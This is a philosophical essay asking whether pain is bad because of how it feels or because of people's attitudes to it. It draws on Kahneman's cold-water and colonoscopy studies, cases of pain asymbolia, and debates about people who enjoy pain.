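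The figure of 210 assumes that every point on the scale stands for the same amount of discomfort, which may not be true. But the long trial consists of the short trial plus more discomfort, so its total is higher however we space the points.

The other way to compare the trials is to use the *peak-end rule*, under which people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last moment. Assuming discomfort in the first minute was highest at the end of that minute, the short trial's peak and end were both about 8.4. The long trial's peak was about 8.3 and its end about 5.7, which average 7.0.

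| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Discomfort at 60 seconds | 8.44 | 8.34 |
| Discomfort at the end | 8.44 | about 5.7 |
| Total discomfort | that of the first minute | about the same, plus about 210 point-seconds |
| Peak-end average | about 8.4 | about 7.0 |

The long trial is therefore worse by total discomfort but better by the peak-end average, and most of the men chose it. The peak-end rule also fits the 11 men whose discomfort barely fell. For them the peak and end were about the same in both trials, and they split almost evenly between the two.

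Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, give a simple argument for adding up suffering. Suppose you need a series of painful daily injections. Having nine instead of seven adds the pain of the eighth and ninth. Anyone who accepts this accepts that the suffering in a series is the sum of the suffering in its parts.

People do not seem to remember their experiences that way. Fredrickson and Kahneman showed students short plotless films, such as one of penguins diving off a glacier, in two versions, one about three times as long as the other. Afterwards the students marked how much pleasure each pleasant film had given them on a line 100 millimetres long. The marks averaged 50 millimetres for the shorter versions and 53 for the longer ones. Fredrickson and Kahneman call this *duration neglect*: the length of an episode has little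 or no independent effect on how people later evaluate it. They explain it by proposing that people remember a few snapshots of an episode rather than all of it.

More recent research supports duration neglect more clearly than it supports a special role for peaks and endings. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and later evaluations, which means the scores account for about a third of the variation in evaluations. But the plain average of all the moments predicted evaluations about as well, and duration had practically no effect. Tully and Meyvis (2016), in *Questioning the End Effect*, reproduced apparent end effects but traced them to other processes, and concluded that a moment does not get extra weight just because it comes last.

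Peaks and endings also matter outside the laboratory. In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 131,000 reports that 1,889 people made during their everyday lives. Peaks and endings had a disproportionate influence on how these people later judged their well-being over the whole period. The size of the influence depended on how general the question was and on whether the researchers looked for the peak among single moments, days or weeks.

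The peak-end rule can lead people to prefer more pain, but so can judging an episode by the plain average of its moments. In an earlier study, Kahneman and a colleague gave people made-up series of discomfort ratings, one for every five minutes of an unpleasant experience. People judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be less bad than the series 2, 5, 8, although it contains the same discomfort plus five more minutes. Adding the last rating lowers the peak-end average from 8 to 6, but it also lowers the plain average from 5 to 4.75.

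### The colonoscopy trial

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a flexible instrument, often to look for cancer. Patients who remember the procedure as very painful may not come back for another. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested whether a gentler ending would make patients remember the procedure as less painful. They randomly assigned 682 patients to a standard procedure or a modified one, in which the doctor let the tip of the instrument rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Patients did not know which version they had.

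Pain in the final three minutes averaged 1.7 out of 10 with the modified procedure and 2.5 with the standard one. When patients later rated the total discomfort of the procedure, the averages were 4.4 and 4.9. Over about five years of follow-up, 53% of the modified group and 48% of the standard group returned for another colonoscopy. That difference could easily be due to chance, and it became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for whether patients had had a colonoscopy before, why they were having this one, and what the doctor found.

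In this trial, unlike in the cold-water experiment, the modified procedure did not involve more total pain than the standard one. It lasted 27.6 minutes on average, against 26.8 for the standard procedure, and average pain was 3.5 against 3.7. Longer procedures were neither more nor less intense, so it is reasonable to multiply the averages, which gives about 97 point-minutes for the modified procedure and 99 for the standard one. No patient experienced both versions and chose between them. The trial is good evidence that a gentler ending makes people remember less pain, but it does not show that patients prefer more pain to less.

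### What the participants got wrong

Kahneman and colleagues call the choice of the long cold-water trial a mistake, and some of the men's beliefs about it were certainly false. After choosing, the men compared the two trials and on average said the long one had caused less discomfort overall. They also tended to say its coldest moment had been less cold, although the coldest water was the same temperature in both. About half knew that the long trial had lasted longer, but knowing this had little influence on their choices. One man compared the durations and muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."

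The men were mistaken about how the trials had felt, not about whether pain is bad. None of them seems to have thought that the additional half-minute was painless or that its pain was worth having. They wanted to repeat whichever trial had hurt less, relied on memory to identify it, and picked the wrong one. The phenomenal view can easily explain this as a factual error. So can most versions of the attitude view, because the men disliked the extra pain while they were feeling it. Only an attitude theorist who judges the trials by a later preference alone, however the person arrived at it, has to say that the long trial was better for the men.

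One reply is that the men's ratings may have answered a different question from the one the researchers had in mind. In *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"* (2000), Kahneman and two of his critics, Ariely and Loewenstein, agree that a patient can properly answer the question "How painful was your colonoscopy?" by describing the worst moment, without mentioning how long the procedure took. Similarly, someone who says that Monday was hotter than the rest of the week is not adding up temperatures. A rating that ignores duration may therefore be a correct answer to a question about intensity.

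Ariely and Loewenstein add that it often makes sense to remember how bad something was separately from how long it lasted. A person choosing between a short luxury cruise and a longer, cheaper one knows how long each will take, and can combine that with a memory of what cruises are like. In their view, a memory without duration causes problems only if the person does not know how long the next experience will last, cannot control its length, and is likely to find it about as long as the previous one. They think these conditions rarely occur together. Colonoscopies do not meet the last condition, because the four experts they asked thought that the length of a patient's previous procedure does not predict the length of the next. A patient who ignores the previous procedure's length when deciding whether to have another is therefore not making a mistake.

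This defence works well for the patients but less well for the men in the cold-water experiment. The men were choosing which trial to repeat exactly, so each trial would last as long as it had before. They were also making a choice rather than describing how intense their pain was. Kahneman thinks people can make the same error outside the laboratory, because they usually evaluate experiences one at a time and nothing draws their attention to duration. He and his critics still disagreed about how often this happens, but he said the exchange had made him more aware of how conversational habits affect people's ratings.

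A more ambitious reply is that the men were right to prefer the long trial because it got better towards the end. Many people would prefer a life that improves to one that declines, even if both contain the same total of pleasure and pain. If the order of experiences can affect the value of a life, perhaps it can also affect the value of 90 seconds in cold water.

The case for adding up moments depends on denying this. Kahneman and Riis call the assumption *separability*, meaning that the order of good and bad feelings makes no difference to their total value. They accept that the order of events can change how the events feel. Tennis is less enjoyable straight after a heavy lunch, and winning $1,000 is less exciting the month after winning $1 million. But adding up the feelings already takes these effects into account. Kahneman and Riis see no compelling reason to think that it matters whether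 a 60-year-old woman was happier in her thirties or her forties. People who prefer an improving life will disagree, and the lottery example gives them no reason to change their minds. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, considers separability one of the two most philosophically problematic assumptions in Kahneman's theory, along with *time neutrality*, the assumption that every moment counts equally, whenever it occurs.

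Even so, the appeal to a better ending does not work well for the cold-water experiment, because it depends on where we say the episode ended. In the short trial the man took his hand out of the water after 60 seconds. Suppose his hand had stopped hurting 30 seconds later. If we count those 30 seconds as part of the episode, it lasted as long as the long trial and ended with no pain, so its peak-end average drops from 8.4 to 4.2 and it is now better than the long trial by the peak-end rule as well as by total discomfort. Moving the boundary changes the peak-end ranking without changing anything the man felt. A whole life has a natural beginning and end, so this problem is less serious for people who care about the shape of a life.

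The researchers also doubt that anyone who chose the long trial would, after 60 seconds at 14 °C, turn down a dry towel to keep a hand in slowly warming water. If the researchers are right, the men would lose their preference for the long trial at the moment they could act on it. In their comments, none of the men mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile.

A better memory can still make more pain worth accepting overall. If a gentler ending spared a man one point of dread for four minutes before his next trial, it would prevent 240 point-seconds of dread while adding 210 of pain. The phenomenal view can count that benefit, because dread is also unpleasant. For colonoscopy patients the benefit could be much greater, because a second examination may find cancer early. Among trial patients who were otherwise less likely to return, 43% came back after the modified procedure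 and 32% after the standard one.

Doctors who wanted to use this effect would have to decide whether to follow the preferences patients have before the procedure or after it. Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree in advance to additional pain to improve their memory of a procedure, but that patients who had been through both versions would probably choose the longer one again. Personal experience usually counts in favour of a choice, but these patients would be relying on a faulty evaluation of theirs. The researchers suspect there may be no simple answer to which preference should prevail. For an ordinary patient, the obvious remedy is to explain both the extra pain and its effect on memory. An informed patient who still wanted the longer procedure would be judging that the benefit was worth the pain, and would not be confused about how much pain there was.

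### Objective happiness

Kahneman initially concluded that researchers should measure how people feel from moment to moment instead of relying on what they say later. In *Objective happiness* (1999), he proposes adding up a person's momentary feelings over time, as in the calculation for cold water, and warns that later evaluations can lead to "absurd preferences". The idea dates back at least to 1881, when the economist Francis Edgeworth, whom Mitrouchev quotes, imagined a machine that would continually record the height of a person's pleasure, so that the area under the curve would give the quantity of happiness.

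Researchers can prompt people at random times during the day to report how they feel, then combine the reports by a fixed rule. The total is "objective" only in that sense, since the reports are still subjective. The person never has to judge the period as a whole.

Kahneman and Riis describe the conflict as one between two selves. The *experiencing self* lives through each moment, while the *remembering self* keeps score and makes decisions. The first corresponds closely to the experiencing subject, and the second is the evaluator working from memory. Kahneman and Riis attribute the choice of the long cold-water trial to "the misguided preferences of the remembering self". They also describe a music lover who delights in a recording of a symphony until a scratch near the end makes a horrible noise. People say that such an ending ruined the whole experience, but Kahneman and Riis answer that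 it ruined only the memory, because the listener had already enjoyed half an hour of music.

They are right that the noise could not make the earlier pleasure less pleasant. But the listener may mean that the performance as a whole was a failure, perhaps because she wanted to hear all of it and didn't. That opinion may be correct even though she remembers every minute of her enjoyment. It would contradict the phenomenal view only if she also denied that the enjoyment had been good.

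Kahneman says that the value of a moment, in his measure of objective happiness, is best understood as the strength of a person's disposition to continue or stop the experience, which is closer to a desire than to a felt quality. This complicates the idea that objective happiness puts the phenomenal view into practice. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova objects that the disposition and the feeling can differ, since someone may find a drug's high pleasant and still want to escape it. She also points out, in *Subjective Well-Being and Kahneman's 'Objective Happiness'* (2005), that participants in these studies usually rate their emotions and do not say whether they want the experience to continue. An attitude theorist could therefore accept a measure based on the wish to continue, while a defender of the phenomenal view would have to insist on ratings of pleasantness.

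Researchers who study subjective well-being usually justify their approach by saying that each person is the best judge of her own life. Alexandrova's main criticism is that, if this is so, they should not use a method that prevents people from reconsidering how their experiences count. For example, a woman might feel elated when she hears that a rival has failed, but later feel ashamed and decide that she was not really happy at the time. Kahneman could reply that her shame is unpleasant, so it will lower her happiness total when she feels it. Alexandrova thinks this misses the point, because the woman is judging the earlier moment, not how she feels now.

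Alexandrova says that if the woman was pleased, nothing can alter that fact, but later reflection can change whether the pleasure counts towards her well-being. Alexandrova even allows the woman to discount it entirely. The phenomenal view has to reject this, because it holds that the elation was good in itself, however spiteful, although the woman may rightly regret what it revealed about her character. Alexandrova's argument shows that people who treat each person as the final judge of her own well-being cannot consistently ignore her later judgement, but it gives no independent reason to treat her as the final judge.

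Her example of a mountaineer who decides that a long and gruelling expedition was as good as life gets raises a different problem. The climb may have been miserable most of the time, so its total could be very low. We can't tell from the verdict alone whether the mountaineer, like the men in the cold-water experiment, remembers the summit and has forgotten the frozen nights, or remembers the nights perfectly well and thinks that climbing mountains was worth them.

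Alexandrova suggests that, for some purposes, researchers could show people a record of their momentary feelings and invite them to revise it in light of their values. If the mountaineer withdrew the verdict after seeing such a record, the verdict probably rested on a bad memory. If the mountaineer stood by it, the disagreement would be about what makes an expedition good, and more facts about pain wouldn't settle it. The mountaineer could still agree that the frozen nights were bad in themselves.

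She also accepts that objective happiness may be the right measure in some settings, such as colonoscopy. Nobody undergoes the procedure to express their values, and the main concern is avoiding unnecessary pain. In her view, deciding where a measure applies is partly an ethical judgement, so psychologists cannot show by experiment alone that momentary feelings are what matters.

### What Kahneman came to think

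Kahneman, Diener and Schwarz wrote in the preface to their 1999 book that the quality of life cannot be reduced to the balance of pleasure and pain. But in his own essay in that book, Kahneman argued that policy should aim to increase objective well-being rather than people's satisfaction. By 2005 he and Riis had withdrawn part of this position. They wrote that people's evaluations of their lives are not just flawed measurements of how they feel, because people care deeply about the story of their life and make decisions based on it.

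In a 2018 interview that Mitrouchev quotes, Kahneman went further and said that people want to be satisfied with their lives, not to be happy in the sense he had been studying. Mitrouchev takes this as a reason to consider basing a theory of welfare on remembered experience instead of momentary experience. Kahneman was more hesitant in *A conversation with Daniel Kahneman* (2022), where he said that he had given up happiness "as the solution" but had not adopted life evaluation in its place. He had found that his theory of well-being did not match what people wanted for themselves, which left him "totally puzzled and baffled", so he moved on to other work.

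The behavioural scientist Paul Dolan replied at the same event that people do not all want the same thing. He had asked a few hundred students at the London School of Economics to choose between being satisfied with their lives and being happy from day to day, and about 40% chose day-to-day happiness. Dolan also reminded Kahneman that people are bad at predicting how they will feel, which was one of Kahneman's own reasons for measuring experience. If people often choose goals that do not make them feel as they expect, wanting something is weak evidence that it is good for them.

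Kahneman answered that he did not know what it would mean to maximise experience over the long term, and that people's long-term decisions follow a different standard. This may be true of someone choosing a career, who can know that the work will be unpleasant and still want to have done it. It does not apply to the men with their hands in cold water, who were trying to avoid pain rather than create a good story, and by that standard most of them chose the wrong trial.

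## Patients who feel pain and do not mind it

The men in the cold-water experiment misremembered their pain, but they disliked it while they felt it. A small number of people with brain damage say that something hurts but do not seem to dislike it at all. If they are right about their own experience, they have the sensation of pain without whatever normally makes it bad. Philosophers have studied them to find out what that is.

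The first of these patients, Anna H., was a 73-year-old saleswoman who came to a clinic at the University of Vienna in August 1927 after a stroke. *Die Schmerzasymbolie* (Jahn and Steinberg, 2020), a history of the condition, describes how her doctors tested her. They pricked, hit and pinched her all over her body, including her face and tongue. They also poured cold water over her limbs, held a flame to her finger and burned magnesium wire in front of her eyes.

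Anna H. noticed all of this. She sometimes twitched or rubbed the spot, but she never fully pulled away or tried to escape. She lifted her skirt to show the doctors a place on her thigh where they could prick her. When they asked whether it hurt, she said yes, and once she thanked them: "that was quite good, that hurt me so much!" She stayed friendly when they threatened her with a knife and a hammer, and she injured herself with needles and tweezers, apparently out of curiosity.

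Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel published Anna H.'s case in 1928 and named the condition *pain asymbolia*. "Asymbolia" was an older term for failing to connect words or other signs with their meaning. She died three months after her stroke, and an autopsy found damage in the left parietal lobe, in the upper rear part of the brain. By 1930 Schilder had collected eleven cases, with causes that included strokes, tumours, an infection and a head injury. He thought the condition was common, but *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts only about 30 reported cases to date.

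The best-known later study is *Asymbolia for pain* (Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda, 1988). Five of the six patients had had strokes and one had a bleed after an injury. The damage was on the left side of the brain in four patients and on the right in two. In all six it included the insula, a region folded deep inside the side of the brain. The patients did not pull away from painful stimuli, and five of them ignored verbal threats.

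Berthier and colleagues gave three of the patients electric shocks of increasing strength. *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2023) reports that these patients first called the current painful at an average of 5.1 milliamps, not significantly different from the average of 3.9 for five people without the condition. But their endurance, a measure based on the gap between the first painful current and the first intolerable one, was more than 600% greater. They seemed to recognise pain at roughly the usual point but not to mind it.

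### Insensitivity, morphine and lobotomy

In 1955 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* wrote about an eight-year-old boy who showed his father his bleeding hand and asked, "Daddy, does that hurt?" The magazine called his condition pain asymbolia. Jahn and Steinberg think this was probably a mistake, because the boy had never felt pain, whereas all of Schilder's patients were adults with brain damage.

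People with *congenital insensitivity to pain* lack the sensation from birth, so they cannot help us find out whether it is bad in itself. *Pain suffering and the self* (Gerrans, 2024) quotes a report of a woman who often smelled her own burning flesh before she noticed an injury. Asymbolics, by contrast, have felt ordinary pain for most of their lives, so they know what the word means. *Pains that Don't Hurt* (Bain, 2014) points out that they also seem even worse than people with congenital insensitivity at learning what to avoid.

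Some patients on morphine say that their pain is still there but no longer bothers them. Philosophers used this as their standard example until they learned about asymbolia. Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, note the example's disadvantages: the effect soon passes, it is ethically difficult to study, and the reports come from people who are "very, very high on morphine".

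Surgeons have also treated chronic pain by lobotomy, an operation on the frontal lobes of the brain. The philosopher R. M. Hare collected their reports for *Pain and Evil* (Hare and Gardiner, 1964). Patients said their pain was as intense as before but no longer troubled them. Some, however, winced and cried out more than they had before the operation. Patients also stopped caring about much else. One patient's son said it would make no difference to his father whether the son announced that he had won a thousand pounds or that he was going outside to shoot himself.

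Bain thinks that lobotomy makes people less anxious about chronic pain without making the pain less unpleasant, since these patients still wince and pull away when something new hurts them, whereas people with pain asymbolia usually do neither. If he is right, a lobotomy patient who says that his pain doesn't bother him may mean that he has stopped worrying about it, and the pain may still feel bad.

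### Two parts of pain

Nikola Grahek's *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* (2007) made asymbolia famous among philosophers. Grahek described it as "pain without painfulness" and inferred, as most writers have since, that ordinary pain has at least two parts. The *sensory* part includes where the pain is, how strong it is and whether it burns or throbs. The *affective* part is its unpleasantness, which normally makes people want to get rid of it. On this account, people with asymbolia have the sensory part without the affective part.

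The distinction between pain and its unpleasantness predates the diagnosis. Aydede and Güzeldere (2002), in *Some Foundational Problems in the Scientific Study of Pain*, trace it to the psychologist E. B. Titchener, who observed that the pain of a toothache is in the tooth, while its unpleasantness "suffuses the whole of present experience". They add that injury signals reach the brain by two roughly distinct pathways. According to *Pain Perception and Modulation*, a recent review, damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the midline of the brain, makes pain less unpleasant but leaves its sensory part intact.

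The usual scientific definition seems to rule out Grahek's description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pain* quotes the International Association for the Study of Pain, which defines pain as an unpleasant experience and says that experiences that resemble pain but are not unpleasant should not be called pain. This definition settles how to use the word, but not what asymbolics feel. Hare says that "pain" sometimes refers to a bare sensation and sometimes to that sensation plus dislike of it. He thinks most people can draw a needle gently across their skin and truthfully say that they feel pain but do not dislike it.

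More seriously, the patients may not have the sensation either. Griffith and Kind point out that when a doctor asked the patient in the 1928 report whether a pinprick had hurt, she said it had, but that she didn't know what it was and perhaps her heart hurt. Two of Schilder and Stengel's later patients remembered someone inflicting pain on them but said they had not felt it. Many asymbolics also have trouble understanding or producing language, which makes their answers hard to interpret. Griffith and Kind conclude that philosophers should stop using the condition as evidence about pain, at least until there are better studies.

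Duval and Klein agree that the cases are rare and ambiguous but think this conclusion is premature. Some patients had no language disorder and still called their experience pain. Patients who never did so may have been insensitive to pain, in which case their doctors misdiagnosed them.

The evidence about the brain also does not fit the two-part account neatly. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes someone who still found pain unpleasant despite damage to the insula on both sides, and reports that no study had replicated the finding of Berthier and colleagues. Gerrans adds that researchers link distress to the front of the insula but asymbolia to damage at the back. He argues that the sensory and affective sides of pain depend on each other too much to come from separate systems. This makes it unlikely that a stroke can remove one part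 of pain and leave the rest unchanged, though it does not rule out a sensation of pain without unpleasantness.

### Korsgaard and Street on the attitude to pain

If the patients do have the sensation, they must lack something else. Rawlette quotes two philosophers whose work suggests that they lack a negative attitude.

Christine Korsgaard writes that "Pain wouldn't hurt if you could just relax and enjoy it." She says that pain is less horrible if you can curb your inclination to fight it, which is why it helps to lie down or take a tranquilliser. She argues that lying down does not change the sensations, so if it makes the pain less painful, painfulness must depend partly on the person's resistance to the sensations and not only on what they are like.

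Korsgaard's phrase "the sensations" is ambiguous. If she means the throbbing and its location, they may well stay the same when someone lies down. But the unpleasantness is also part of how pain feels, and that may change. A woman who lies down with a headache would normally say that it feels better. To refute the phenomenal view, Korsgaard would need a case in which the pain feels exactly the same but has become less bad.

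Korsgaard's remark about relaxing and enjoying pain is compatible with both views. If someone managed to enjoy a pain, a defender of the phenomenal view would say that the experience had become pleasant and was therefore good. Fighting a pain may *cause* it to be unpleasant, just as disapproving of large families can cause displeasure at the sight of one, but Korsgaard's argument requires the stronger claim that the unpleasantness *consists* in the resistance.

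Sharon Street describes pain as a sensation that a creature "unreflectively takes" to count in favour of doing whatever would avoid, lessen or stop it. She says the badness of pain depends on our evaluative attitudes. Anna H. was not in pain by this description, since she apparently saw no reason to avoid the needle.

The attitude Street describes is unreflective, so it is closer to a felt desire than to an opinion. Suppose a man decides that pain is unimportant, then burns his hand and snatches it away. He has still unreflectively treated the sensation as a reason to get away from the heat. Even if Street is right that attitudes make pain bad, it does not follow that the man's considered judgement can stop it from being bad.

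### Rawlette's reply and the leprosy gloves

Rawlette agrees that pain has at least two parts and that asymbolia-like states leave the sensory part in place. She thinks the missing part is a felt quality, "a feeling of badness". She argues that it cannot just be avoidance behaviour, because people sometimes pull away by reflex without consciously feeling pain, or a conscious plan to avoid something, because newborn babies seem to feel pain and cannot make plans. She also rejects the idea that it is a state of the body, because an injection of adrenaline does not change people's mood by itself. Whether they become cheerful or irritable depends on the situation.

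These arguments work against the alternatives she lists, but Korsgaard and Street can accept all of them. A baby that cannot plan may still feel an urge to get away from whatever is hurting it, and an attitude theorist can say that asymbolics lack this urge.

Rawlette draws evidence from Paul Brand, a doctor who spent years trying to protect people with leprosy. The disease had destroyed the feeling in their hands and feet, so they injured themselves without noticing. Brand made gloves and socks with pressure sensors that signalled when a patient was doing something harmful. The patients understood that they might lose a finger or toe, but they carried on. A colleague told Brand that the system would never work "unless the signal really hurts".

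Brand's team then built a version that caused pain in a part of the body that still had feeling. The patients switched it off.

The first device gave the patients a correct opinion about what they were doing to their hands, but the opinion did not motivate them enough to stop. Rawlette concludes that for the mind to register harm effectively, it needs something that is both felt and motivating, and she thinks the badness of pain is exactly that. An attitude theorist would say that the patients switched off the second device because they wanted the pain to stop, and that this desire made the pain bad. Rawlette would say that they wanted it to stop because it felt bad. Brand's work cannot show who is right, because the bad feeling and the desire never occurred separately in his patients.

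The second device counts against the idea that pain is bad only as a sign of injury. The signal could have saved the patients' fingers, so they had good reason to put up with it, but they evidently objected to the pain itself.

### Klein and Bain on caring about one's body

Some asymbolics also fail to react to danger, which a missing response to pain does not explain. One patient recognised the horn of a lorry bearing down on him but did not move, and the lorry almost ran him over. Most of the patients in the 1988 study did nothing when researchers warned them that something painful was coming. Schilder later wrote that one could speak of "an asymbolia for danger".

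The philosopher Colin Klein (2015) uses these failures to argue, in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, that asymbolics have lost a general capacity to care about their bodily integrity. He thinks of a pain as a kind of command, such as an order not to put weight on an injured toe, as Klein and Duval (2023) explain in *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?*. In his view, the patients' pain is normal, but they no longer have the concern for their bodies that would make them obey it. Klein and Duval compare this with *depersonalisation*, a feeling of detachment from oneself. In 1928 the psychologist Pierre Janet described a patient who said that a pain "did not reach the soul".

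Bain compares the two main explanations to a burglary. In Grahek's version, the security system detects the intruder but the alarm does not sound, while in Klein's the alarm sounds and nobody responds. Bain accepts that the patients have stopped caring about their bodies, but he doubts that their pain is as unpleasant as anyone else's. The patients in the 1988 study reported no unpleasantness, and none of them winced. It is also not obvious why indifference to their bodies would stop an unpleasant pain from motivating them, since a person who does not care whether her hand is injured could still want the pain in it to stop.

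He therefore combines the two explanations. On his view, a pain is unpleasant when the experience represents damage to the body *as bad*, and only someone who cares about her body can experience damage as bad. He illustrates this with two people watching a rock fall towards a vase. Both see that the vase will break, but only the one who cares about it is afraid for it. Similarly, an asymbolic patient can feel that something is damaging her hand without the damage striking her as bad, so the experience is not unpleasant and she does not pull away.

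Schilder and Stengel's patient still drank when she was thirsty, so she had apparently not stopped caring about her body altogether, which is a difficulty for this account. Bain suggests that caring about damage may be separate from caring about the body's needs. This is possible, but he has no independent evidence for it. He also warns that all his conclusions are tentative because the case studies are few, mostly old and not entirely consistent.

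If Bain is right, the patients' experience is not unpleasant, so it is not bad in itself on both the phenomenal view and the attitude view. If Klein is right and the pain is as unpleasant as ever, a defender of the phenomenal view would have to say that the needle was as bad for Anna H., who was thanking her doctors, as it would have been for anyone else. An attitude theorist could still say that it was not bad for her at all.

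Patients who felt unpleasant pain and did not mind it would be a very useful test, but there is little evidence that these patients' pain was unpleasant. Jahn and Steinberg report that Anna H.'s expression changed as it would in someone feeling ordinary pain. But she also laughed and seemed ticklish, and most of what other patients said and did suggests that they felt nothing unpleasant.

In *Suffering Pains*, Massin (2019) treats pain as a bodily sensation and suffering as an attitude towards it. He argues that suffering is the correct reaction to pain, as fear is the correct reaction to danger. On this view, a patient who felt pain and did not suffer would be making a mistake. A defender of the phenomenal view should disagree. If the sensation was not unpleasant, Anna H. was right not to mind it for its own sake, but she was wrong to be unconcerned about the flame, because burns are harmful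 whether or not they hurt.

### Indifference without a judgement

If we accept the patients' reports, the sensation of pain is not always bad in itself. The phenomenal view can easily accommodate this, because on that view the unpleasantness of an experience is what is bad. It can also accommodate Bain's claim that pain is unpleasant only for people who care about their bodies. Caring would then help determine how an injury feels, but the feeling would still be what is bad.

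After a stroke, Anna H. did not mind being hurt. She had not reasoned her way to thinking that her pain was unimportant, and patients on morphine or after lobotomy did not reason their way to indifference either. We also know of no conflict between Anna H.'s feelings and her opinion, since she said that being hurt was fine and it does not seem to have felt bad.

A conflict between opinion and felt experience would require someone like a Stoic who believes that pain is not an evil but finds a burn as awful as other people do. His opinion might help him keep calm, which might make the burn less unpleasant. Hare imagines a man who, after long practice, no longer dislikes lying on a bed of nails, although his sensations are otherwise the same as anyone else's would be. If the man took up the practice because he believed that pain did not matter, his belief would have helped make the nails less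 unpleasant. But on the phenomenal view, his first night on them was as bad as it felt, even though he already held that belief.

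## People who enjoy pain

Many people without brain damage go further than Anna H. and seek out pain. They ask a masseur to press harder, order the hottest curry on the menu, jump into icy lakes and watch films that terrify them. The philosopher L. W. Sumner gives the example of pressing a loose tooth and enjoying the sharp twinge.

In *The badness of pain*, the philosopher Gwen Bradford (2020) calls enjoyed pains "hurts so good" experiences. She thinks the pain is still unpleasant and people like it anyway, so these cases test the phenomenal view better than asymbolia does. If she is right, the phenomenal view implies that the pain is bad for these people too.

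People also choose pain that they do not like. Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, describes cleaning a fresh wound with rubbing alcohol and wanting to feel the sting, but only as a sign that the alcohol is working. Hare mentions people who willingly accept a pain they dislike because they think it will purge their sins. The phenomenal view is consistent with these cases, since a pain can be bad in itself and still worth having all things considered.

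A hard massage could be the same kind of case as the rubbing alcohol. Mitchell (2022), in *Liking That It Hurts*, points out that someone who has painful massages for a bad back will probably say "It hurts, but it's good for me" rather than "I like it because it hurts". Only a person who likes the hurting itself is a problem for the phenomenal view. Bradford accepts that people may start to enjoy a pain because they associate it with health or achievement, but she thinks many come to enjoy the feeling for its own sake. As evidence, she says that people who love spicy food are disappointed when it does not burn, as are fans of horror films when they feel no horror.

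### Dolorism and the massage that adds up to nothing

*Dolorism* is Bradford's name for the theory that pain is bad because it feels bad, which is the phenomenal view applied to pain. Rachels (1998) defends a position of this kind, on which every unpleasant experience is bad in some way and every pleasant one is good in some way.

Suppose a massage gives a customer 10 units of pleasure and 10 of displeasure, and she loves it and books another. A dolorist who also counts pleasure as good has to subtract the displeasure from the pleasure, which leaves zero. On this view, the massage was worth no more to her than an hour of feeling nothing.

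The dolorist can reply that if she loved the massage, she must have had more pleasure than displeasure. If she had 16 units of pleasure and 10 of displeasure, the massage has a value of 6, so it was good for her overall.

Bradford answers this with a massage that hurts more and more over the course of an hour, while the customer enjoys it just as much throughout. With 16 units of pleasure at every stage, the two ways of valuing it come apart:

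| Stage of the massage | Pleasure | Displeasure | Value if displeasure always counts against it | Value if enjoyment cancels the badness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Middle | 16 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| End | 16 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

According to the dolorist, the massage gets steadily less good for her and is worth nothing by the end. Bradford thinks its value stays the same as long as her enjoyment does. Hawkins agrees in *Subjectivists Should Say* and adds that we do not ordinarily think such experiences are even slightly bad for the people who enjoy them.

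This argument is weaker than the table makes it look, because it depends on what "enjoys it just as much" means. If the phrase describes how pleasant the massage is overall, the customer has already accounted for the pain, and the dolorist should not subtract it again. A massage that hurts more but is equally pleasant overall must contain more pleasure to offset the extra pain. Bradford needs a case in which the pleasure alone stays constant, and a customer who reports that she is still enjoying herself may not be able to tell us whether her pleasure has stayed constant.

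### Heathwood's desire theory

A different response is that a massage is not unpleasant for someone who likes it. Heathwood's theory of pleasure has this result. In his final version:

*A sensation S, occurring at time t, is a sensory pleasure at t if and only if the person who has S desires at t, intrinsically and of S itself, that S be occurring at t.*

Heathwood uses "desire" to mean simply being in favour of something, or giving it a mental "thumbs up", which does not require a considered judgement. His definition requires the desire to be intrinsic, because otherwise the sting of the alcohol would count as a pleasure. The desire must also be about the particular sensation, while the person is having it. Heathwood imagines longing for the taste of a sugary cereal he loved as a child, then finding it much too sweet. He wanted that kind of taste, but he does not want the particular taste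 he is now having.

Heathwood likewise defines a sensation as unpleasant when the person feeling it intrinsically desires that it not be occurring. He had considered defining pain this way, but an itch can be unwanted without being painful. He thinks unpleasantness is what matters morally anyway, since someone who tormented people with only itchy sweaters and nausea would still be a torturer.

On this theory, if the customer wants the ache for its own sake and has no desire for it to stop, the ache is a pleasure and involves no displeasure. Heathwood loves vindaloo, which his mother finds painful. He says she would be wrong to conclude from her own experience that his sensations are unpleasant. He also points out that a hedonist who accepts his theory thereby holds a version of the desire theory of value, because facts about pleasure are then facts about desire. *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*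 (Heathwood 2022) discusses whether desire theorists should say that frustrated desires or aversions are what is bad for people. The customer has no frustrated desire for the ache to stop and no aversion to it, so on either view nothing about the massage is bad for her.

Feldman thinks a sensation is a pleasure when the person feeling it is pleased by it, so the burn of a chilli can be a sensory pleasure for one diner and agony for another. He rejects explaining pleasure by desire because a person can want a sensation for its own sake without finding it pleasant. His example is a scientist who makes himself dizzy for research, loses interest in the research, and still wants to feel dizzy. Feldman says the dizziness may still not be a pleasure.

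Heathwood replies that if the scientist really wants the dizziness for its own sake, he is attracted to it, so he likes it and therefore finds it pleasant. The step from attraction to liking is doubtful, since addicts can be strongly attracted to a drug they no longer enjoy. Heathwood could answer that an addict craves the drug beforehand but may not be attracted to the sensation when it comes. He would then have to show that anyone who is attracted to a sensation while feeling it also likes it.

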